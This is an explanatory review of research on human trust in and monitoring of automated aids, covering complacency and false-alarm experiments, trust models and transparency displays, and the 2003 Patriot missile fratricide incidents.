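An operator who leaves automation switched on has to notice when it fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this in two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. An earlier Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes a version with 24 adults aged 19 to 43 in detail.

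Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while automation monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer away from its normal position. The automation detected and corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between two levels every ten minutes for the rest. In the constant group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. The alternating group switched between these same two levels. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was detecting far fewer of the automation's failures than the alternating group. The alternating group was catching more than 80%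 of them after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low throughout. When watching the gauges was the only task, both constant and alternating reliability led to very good detection.

The researchers had predicted this result from work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. Her account fits the surprising finding that automation with constant reliability produced poor monitoring whether it caught 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions. But 24 people divided among several conditions are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two levels.

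The instructions may have contributed to the low detection rates. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, so participants who rarely checked the gauges were partly doing as they were told. But the experimenters also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why one group did so much better.

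Less reliable automation can therefore make the whole system safer, up to a point. The alternating automation caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, and an operator who catches 80% of the remainder raises the total to 94%. With automation that always catches 87.5%, the operator has to catch 55% of the remainder to reach the same total. Lee and See's review showed that a short spell of manual work has a similar effect, without making the automation itself worse. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation improved, but they still detected fewer malfunctions than the others.

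### Seeing an aid make mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of what happens when people notice errors, which they failed to do in the gauge experiment. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer.

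The students first regarded the aid as trustworthy, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Their initial expectations may be part of the reason, since Lee and See note that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find it imperfect. An error on an easy slide could be especially damaging to trust, because a person who spotted the soldier at once may conclude that the aid is useless, even though it might do better than they would on difficult slides.

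Telling students why the aid might err prevented much of this loss. It raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust. An explanation can thus repair trust without improving calibration, which requires helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose an aid mistakes human-shaped shadows for soldiers. A student who knows this should trust it less on slides full of shadows and no less on the others. But if the explanation only makes the error seem forgivable, the student will trust the aid more on every slide, including those full of shadows.

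In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier experiment from the same group, 91 students viewed 226 slides, with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was about twice as common as disuse (0.27 against 0.13). This is compatible with the later result, though the two seem to conflict, because a person can distrust an aid in general and still accept a particular wrong answer when the slide is hard to read. The balance between misuse and disuse did not depend on the aid's reliability, which is more worrying, because well-calibrated students would have relied much less on the 60% aid than on the 90% one.

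### False alarms and misses

An aid that watches for danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Meyer distinguishes acting on alarms (compliance) from relaxing when the aid is silent (reliance), which suggests that the two errors should affect operators differently. False alarms give operators a reason to doubt alerts, while misses give them a reason to doubt silence and check the raw data more often. If operators responded ideally, false alarms would affect only compliance and misses would affect only reliance.

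Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 undergraduates, who earned $9 an hour plus bonuses. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and reported a failure whenever its value left a permitted range. Failures occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid to help detect failures, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Both of these groups knew which kind of error to expect.

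| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the 40 trials with a failure | 40 | 8 |
| Alarms on the 40 trials without one | 32 | 0 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 56% | 100% |
| Chance that silence is correct | 100% | 56% |
| Students' detection score | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Students' tracking error | 243 | 182 |

The detection score measures how well students told failures from normal trials, and the group without an aid scored 3.03. The students whose aid gave false alarms scored significantly lower, so they would have done better without it. They accepted 93% of real alarms, but also 35% of false ones. The students whose aid missed failures responded to every alarm and caught 95% of the failures it missed. But this vigilance also led them to make more false reports of their own, and they disagreed with the aid on 18% of the trials in which it was correctly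 silent.

False alarms also affected behaviour while the aid was silent, which Meyer's analysis does not predict. Before any alarm sounded, students whose aid was prone to false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect aid, although their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms had reduced reliance on silence as well as compliance with alarms. But the students may have had a more sensible reason to check early. Their aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, and checking an alarm meant reading a difficult gauge, so it may have helped to start reading before the alarm sounded.

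In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones with automated aids that were 60% or 100% reliable. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms there drew attention to the gauges and away from other tasks. Results are mixed on whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Some drone simulations have found that they largely do, while other experiments have found that misses also slightly reduce compliance with alarms. Most recently, *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) studied the question with a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

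Designers care about the difference because they can usually trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence an alarm needs. Dixon and colleagues judge false alarms more damaging overall. The detection scores support this, though the difference in tracking error between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Their result does not show where to set the threshold of a real alarm, because failures occurred in half of their trials and a miss had little consequence for the student, whereas an aircraft may fly for years without the fault in question and a single miss may destroy it.

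People also judge alarms by what others tell them. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

### Trust as a running count

In a rough model of how trust falls and recovers, trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the weight of the successes an operator has seen and *b* is the weight of the failures. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Suppose each success adds 1 to *a*, but each failure adds 3 to *b* because failures make a stronger impression. One failure then lowers trust to 8/13, or 0.62. Twelve successes in a row raise it back to 20/25, or 0.80.

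If trust starts at *t* and a failure has weight *w*, restoring trust takes *wt*/(1 − *t*) successes. For a starting level of 0.95 and a weight of 3, that is 57 successes. A longer record makes trust fall less after a failure but does not reduce the number of successes needed to restore it. With the same weight, an operator with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 starts at 0.80 and drops only to 0.78 after a failure, but still needs 12 successes to return to 0.80.

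Because this model gives failures extra weight, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time eventually settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. An operator who reads that number as the chance of success will keep underrating the machine, however long they use it. It would be more accurate to count successes and failures equally, and to consider the consequences of a failure separately when deciding whether to rely on the machine.

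People seem to give failures extra weight. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants studied a series of images and then tried to recognise them in 40 trials. In each trial they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. This supports giving failures a weight above 1, but the value of 3 used here is only an illustration.

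The model counts only what the operator observes. An unnoticed failure counts as a success, so the inattentive operators in the gauge experiment could have gained trust in the automation while it was failing. An operator who has switched to manual control sees no successes, so trust stays at the level it fell to. The model also ignores the order of events, whereas people may give recent ones more weight. Modellers can correct for that by shrinking *a* and *b* slightly before each new event. A single ratio describes only average performance, so the model needs separate counts for an operator who uses an aid in both clear and cluttered conditions.

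To fit a model of this kind, researchers ask people for trust ratings during a task and choose the starting values and weights that bring the model's output closest to those ratings. They then test the model on ratings they did not use for fitting. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* with 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants decided how widely the robots should spread out, balancing speed against the chance of detecting a survivor, and also did subtraction problems. They reported each rise or fall in trust in steps of 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused and prompted them for one.

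Their model carries over most of a person's trust from one moment to the next and adjusts it for how the search is going compared with expectations. It has separate settings for good and bad spells, so trust can fall faster than it rises, or the reverse. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. About 59% of participants reacted at similar speeds to good and bad spells, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. The last group is about four people, so its share of any wider population is very uncertain.

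Models fitted to these groups had a smaller worst-case error than one model fitted to everybody. For the two lopsided groups, they also did better on this measure than models fitted to each individual, apparently because people reacted differently in the second session and the individual models had fitted the first one too closely. Even when a model forecasts trust ratings tolerably well, its fitted numbers may be a poor account of why people give those ratings. For the group that lost trust quickly, the number linking performance to trust is negative, so within a good or a bad spell, better searching slightly lowers the trust that the model predicts.

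### Students, low stakes and short sessions

Most of this evidence comes from students or other volunteers in simulations. In a comparison that Lee and See describe, students had more confidence in themselves than pilots did, tended to distrust automation, and handed fewer tasks to it. The researchers attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. Experiments on students may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained crew would reject a useful system. They probably do not exaggerate complacency to the same degree, since experienced pilots also missed failures when they had other work to do.

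In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators a flight simulation with four tasks. The aviators could hand these tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. How much they said they trusted the automation did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over tasks that changed continuously, such as tracking, and more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Using it improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

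Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect, and the result does not directly contradict Lee's. His model tracked changes in both trust and self-confidence for each operator, and a trust questionnaire does not measure whether an aviator could do the task better by hand. The study is still a good reason not to predict what a crew will do from trust scores alone.

Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators' trust in a pasteurisation plant rested first on faith in the automation, and only later on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), but found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This evidence does not justify planning training around a fixed sequence of stages.

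Low stakes raise a deeper doubt about these experiments, because trust by definition involves exposure to harm. A student who overlooks a soldier on a slide loses nothing important. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose that trust explains how an aid's errors change behaviour only when operators have a clear choice about whether to depend on it and doing so carries some risk. If they are right, trust played little part in some low-stakes experiments, which instead measured how people save effort. Bonuses help, but the risk of losing a few dollars is a poor substitute for the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Real danger could make some operators check the aid more carefully and leave others too busy to check it at all.

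Automation also fails far more often in the laboratory than in most real use. The students in Dixon's experiment saw an imperfect aid make 32 errors in 40 minutes, and the participants in the gauge experiment worked with their automation for only 100 minutes. These experiments show how people respond to a run of errors, but they show little about a pilot who flies with the same system for years, as F-16 pilots have with automatic ground collision avoidance, and who may learn about its failures mostly from other pilots.

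## Experiments on showing operators what the automation knows

If an automated system can estimate how likely it is to be right in a given case, a display can warn the operator when a mistake is likely. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots who had to deal with ice on their aircraft.

### A confidence display for pilots in icing

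Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, suddenly losing much of its lift. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but pushing the nose down can make a tail stall worse. A wrong first response is therefore dangerous, especially close to the ground.

The pilots had an aid for detecting and responding to icing. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and was sometimes wrong. Each pilot flew 28 landing approaches in a simulator on a moving platform. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 saw a continuously updated graph of the aid's confidence, meaning its estimate of how well it could do its task at that moment. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, calls this graph a trend display, which showed both the current confidence and how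 it had changed.

Pilots who had the graph of the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it did not work. If the aircraft responds badly, a recent fall in the aid's confidence gives the pilot good reason to try something else. Pilots who know only that the aid is usually right have little reason to suspect it, and may try the same remedy harder.

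The graph also encouraged a crude rule. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the pilots were less prone to automation bias, but many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct. Low confidence is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't prove the advice wrong. If an aid choosing between wing and tail is right in 60% of low-confidence cases, a pilot who always does the opposite will be right in 40% of them.

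Because the comparison group had no case-by-case information, the experiment does not show whether pilots used the current level, the trend or both. The benefit also depends on a good estimate, and a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the input is unfamiliar.

### Three levels of transparency

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues, working for the US Army, proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts the things a display might show besides confidence. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the model partly to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, and partly to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, understands it and then projects what will happen next.

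The model has three levels. In an invented example, a planning system must send either a drone or a boat to search a harbour:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing, and its goal | "Search the harbour. Send the drone." |
| 2 | Why | "Speed matters most in this mission, and the drone is faster." |
| 3 | What it expects, and with what uncertainty | "Arrival in 14 minutes, or 20 if the rain spreads. The forecast is uncertain." |

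Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively, so a display at the third level includes the other two. The scheme is a useful checklist, but its levels have proved hard to distinguish. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, found that designers had put the same content at different levels, sometimes within a single interface. Two experiments that both report a benefit from "level 2" may therefore have tested displays with different content. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted the experiments to include a baseline control condition, and judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model.

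### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Most of the evidence on the model comes from simulations in which one person directs several uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of vehicles using software that recommended plans. As the display gave more information, they accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

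Other early results were less consistent. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that explaining the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but that in some of them further information made it worse. Mercado's participants trusted the system more only once the display included uncertainty, but Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further. In an interface test in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to consider the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better with it. Choosing the display that users liked best could therefore have led to worse performance.

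Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of larger experiments using the same task, which makes their results easier to compare. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles based on arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicles. The weight of each criterion depended on the mission, and factors such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

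The simpler display showed how the aid weighted the three criteria. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle it rated better on each, which outside factors it had included and how much it expected each to matter. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The 64 students who saw no confidence information had these results:

| | Simpler display | More transparent display |
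|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Weighting the first two rows by how often the aid was right gives about 82% correct choices with the simpler display and 87% with the more transparent one. The same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid. Practice and test missions are not strictly comparable, but the students seem to have done no better with the simpler display than alone. On their own, the students were right more often than the aid, so it could help only if they could tell its good advice from its bad.

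The more transparent display helped them do that, but almost entirely by making them more likely to accept good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, although the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. This partly answers the objection that explanations make people trust wrong advice, since on average the explanation made them neither more nor less likely to accept it. Other experiments support the objection better. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara's group in which more transparency led people to reject less wrong advice and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The students in Dzindolet's study also trusted an aid more after an explanation, even when that trust was unwarranted.

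The reliability of the aid affects which mistake an explanation can prevent. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people used an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions and gave a medium or high level of detail. With medium detail, people made less use of good advice when it came from the less reliable aid. High detail removed that difference, so it prevented disuse, but it did not prevent misuse. People given high detail rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. Those using the more reliable aid probably examined the explanation less closely because the aid was usually right, a form of complacency.

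High detail also cut the time per correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 on a scale of 100, so showing more information doesn't have to mean more work. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from their icons and graphs, since earlier experiments had mostly used text. A graph can show the result of a calculation the operator would otherwise have to do, whereas text explaining the calculation adds to what the operator has to read.

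### Labels for high and low confidence

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment did the same missions with a label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The experimenters explained both figures in advance, and the aid's accuracy matched them.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | 60% | 90% |
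| Students accepted correct advice | 87% | 91% |
| Students rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |

Students who saw the labels relied on the aid less, and took longer, when its confidence was lower. But their overall results were no better than those of students without labels, because losses on one kind of mission offset their gains on the other. When the label read "somewhat confident", they caught more wrong advice but also rejected more good advice.

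These figures imply that students chose correctly on about 88% of the highly confident missions, where accepting every recommendation would have given 90%. On the other missions they scored about 82%, compared with 60% for blind acceptance. Their own checking therefore improved accuracy only on the less confident missions. Students would have used the label better by checking highly confident advice less and the rest more. This assumes that wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it are equally serious. If accepting wrong advice could mean firing on a friendly aircraft, checking the confident recommendations might be worthwhile even if it meant rejecting some correct ones.

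Several differences could explain why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students. The pilots were experts, and they saw a continuous trend instead of two labels. They may also have needed the information more, because a pilot cannot usually see the tail from the cockpit, while the students could check every part of a recommendation against figures on the screen. Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review also had mixed results. Alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only two states, but exact percentages or odds did not help people judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots.

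### Information that improves judgment and information that raises trust

Recent experiments help to distinguish displays that improve resolution from those that only increase trust. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, including two new ones. Across all six, the more transparent display helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also made them faster, reduced workload, increased trust and made them more inclined to agree with the aid. As in 2024, people improved by accepting more of the correct advice, and did not reliably reject more of the wrong advice.

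The two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, also tested whether people would read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. The students could choose the simpler or the more transparent display for each mission. They chose the more transparent one only 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. Nearly a quarter of the students in the second experiment never chose it.

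Participants who could choose how much detail to see sensibly asked for more when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. In the second experiment, students still trusted the aid more when they had the choice than when they had only the simpler display.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effects of extra information from those of the recommendation. Extra information made people faster, reduced workload and raised trust overall, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected the information to be most useful to people who had to decide without advice, and those people did seem to examine it more closely. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that a display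 works, and a test should include enough wrong advice to show whether operators can catch it.

### Warning users only when they rely too much

People can also stop noticing a permanent display. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried warning users only when their behaviour suggested they trusted the system too much or too little.

Their method uses four probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the automation does a task correctly, and *m* the chance that the user does it correctly by hand. Let *t* be the user's estimate of *a*, and *s* the user's estimate of *m*. Over-trust occurs when *t* > *s* although *a* < *m*, so the user prefers the automation but would do better alone. Under-trust occurs when *t* < *s* although *a* > *m*. This is narrower than Muir's definition, because it counts only errors that lead to the wrong choice. For example,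 a user who thinks the automation is right 95% of the time when it is right 90% of the time is not over-trusting it by this definition if they would be right only 75% of the time by hand.

Software cannot observe *t* or *s*, so Okamura and Yamada inferred them from what the user did. In an online simulation, people flew a drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes, either with the drone's automatic inspection or by studying a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the inspection's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen gauge showed everyone the drop. If a user chose automatic inspection in the storm, and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the software gave a cue. Different groups got different cues, and one group got none.

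Of 194 people who took part, 116 inspected enough checkpoints for the analysis. Most of the others had strayed off the route. The results for the later part of the storm were:

| Cue | Inspected by hand | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people inspected by hand 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, not a significant change, even though they had heard the thunder, lost visibility and had the gauge in view. Every group with a cue inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than in good weather. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best, perhaps because it referred to the user's choice, while the other cues were only general warnings.

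The evidence for better performance is weaker. People who got the written message distinguished potholes from sound road significantly better than those without a cue, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct inspections. Even people with the best cue scored only 72%. Switching completely to working by hand in the storm would have raised their score to about 88%, the accuracy of people who worked by hand in those conditions.

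The method also treats reliance as evidence of trust. Okamura and Yamada expected an inspection by hand to take about 15 seconds and an automatic one about 10, and there was a time limit, so some people may have used the automation to save time even though they distrusted it. The researchers suggest adjusting the calculation for such motives. Outside a simulation, it is harder to find out when the person would do better than the machine. The experimenters controlled the weather and the automation's accuracy, whereas a real system would have to estimate both *a* and *m*, and would discourage good decisions if its estimates were wrong.

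### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, new displays showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant. The automation included controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which block an action when conditions make it unsafe. In the third, automation carried out procedures that operators would normally perform step by step, and separate displays showed its activity.

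The displays improved crews' performance in the first two studies, and the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports faster responses with component-level displays. The third study did not reproduce the benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts more like an agent, the kind most military research on transparency examines.

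The studies differed in both the automation and the displays, so they do not show which difference mattered. Perhaps a message about a component explains something the operator is already looking at. For example, "held shut by interlock" explains why a valve will not open. An account of a procedure in progress, however, may give the crew a second activity to follow alongside the plant.

Skraaning and colleagues also question whether operators should always see into their automation. They point to electronic stability control in cars, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It saves thousands of lives a year without showing drivers how it works, and a driver in a skid could not use the explanation anyway. They argue that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them, and they cite a 2009 control-room experiment in which extra information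 distracted crews from their main tasks. But hiding a function is safe only if the function does not need the operator's help when it fails. For complex systems, they propose an intermediate design that gives operators a simplified reason for each action instead of the full workings.

### When there is no time to read

Students using the more transparent vehicle display still took almost 11 seconds over each correct decision, even with no other tasks. In the invented requirement for a gun turret, the gunner had 10 seconds to identify a drone and fire by hand. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments transparency did not offset the harm from severe time pressure or other tasks. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions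 and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding workload, but even these professionals took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning.

Taylor describes a virtual-reality test in which automation flew a dogfight while the pilot did other tasks and could take over at any time. The pilot's head-mounted display showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, its estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds, and a warning of upcoming violent manoeuvres. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute reliably. The automation also revised its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a rate that a person could follow. A slowed display can lag behind what the aircraft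 is doing. Airline crews have also misunderstood their automation, even though its mode labels are short and quick to read.

Operators can learn part of the explanation before the task, because much of what they need to know does not change from minute to minute. Bhaskara gives an example from Joseph Lyons, who studies trust in robots. A robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can foresee trouble if the ground sensors have been compromised. If an instructor teaches how the robot works beforehand, the display needs to show only that the sensors are unreliable during the mission.

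Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, provide some evidence for this approach. Before a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, they told some participants which features of the situation the aid used to make its recommendations. Those participants followed the aid more and performed better. Greater compliance helped because the aid's advice was good enough. With a worse aid, people would also need to learn from the same instruction when to reject the advice.

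Operators also need practice with the display. In the second of the 2025 vehicle experiments, students who started with the more transparent display were no better at telling good advice from bad than students who started with the simpler one. Among students who used these displays in the last of three blocks, after 100 missions of experience, the more transparent one gave a clear advantage. A unit may therefore benefit little from a new display if it has no time to train on it, and a buyer who tests a display briefly with novices may reject a good design.

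Debriefing could supply the longer explanations, although none of these experiments tested it. The students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, but crews in combat often cannot know this at the time. With a recording of what the system detected, what it recommended and why, crews could review their decisions afterwards and see where they had accepted wrong advice or refused good advice.

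## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews of the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. Its software tracks and classifies each object the radar detects, for instance as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

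Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. Patriot guards lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are easier to misidentify. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to control each step of the interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down. In his view, the Army trusted automatic mode too much after the war, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

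In 2003 the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The units were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. This record gave crews good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles, but it did not show that the system could tell missiles from friendly aircraft.

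### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system in which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile struck the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

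The crew could have delayed firing and kept watching the track, and the board thought the software would then probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew could also have asked others about the track, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which is slow when a missile seems to be a minute away. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

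### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying it back to his carrier. UPI (2003) reported that White had written about having to steer clear of Patriot batteries.

There are two accounts of how Patriot missiles shot down the Navy jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's. In that account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident that they were tracking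 a missile, and the command centre ordered two launches.

In Hawley's version, the ballistic missile on the screen was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer running the battle at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten.

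| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The first available launcher therefore fired. Near the end of its flight, this type of Patriot missile uses its own seeker to search for its target. Because there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found White's jet instead.

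Central Command said the operators misidentified the jet and then fired deliberately. Hawley says the safeguard added after the first accident failed because the same order had a different effect in each mode. Neither account includes how long the operators had, and the task force warned that the data on these incidents were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Central Command did not explain in its summary how the operators confused the jet with a ballistic missile, which is much faster. A crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

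### How many alarms are false

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged enemy missiles nine times. The task force rounded this ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. Suppose the software recognises every hostile missile but also labels a small share of friendly flights as hostile. That share is an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

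| Friendly flights labelled hostile | False alarms per real missile | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% |

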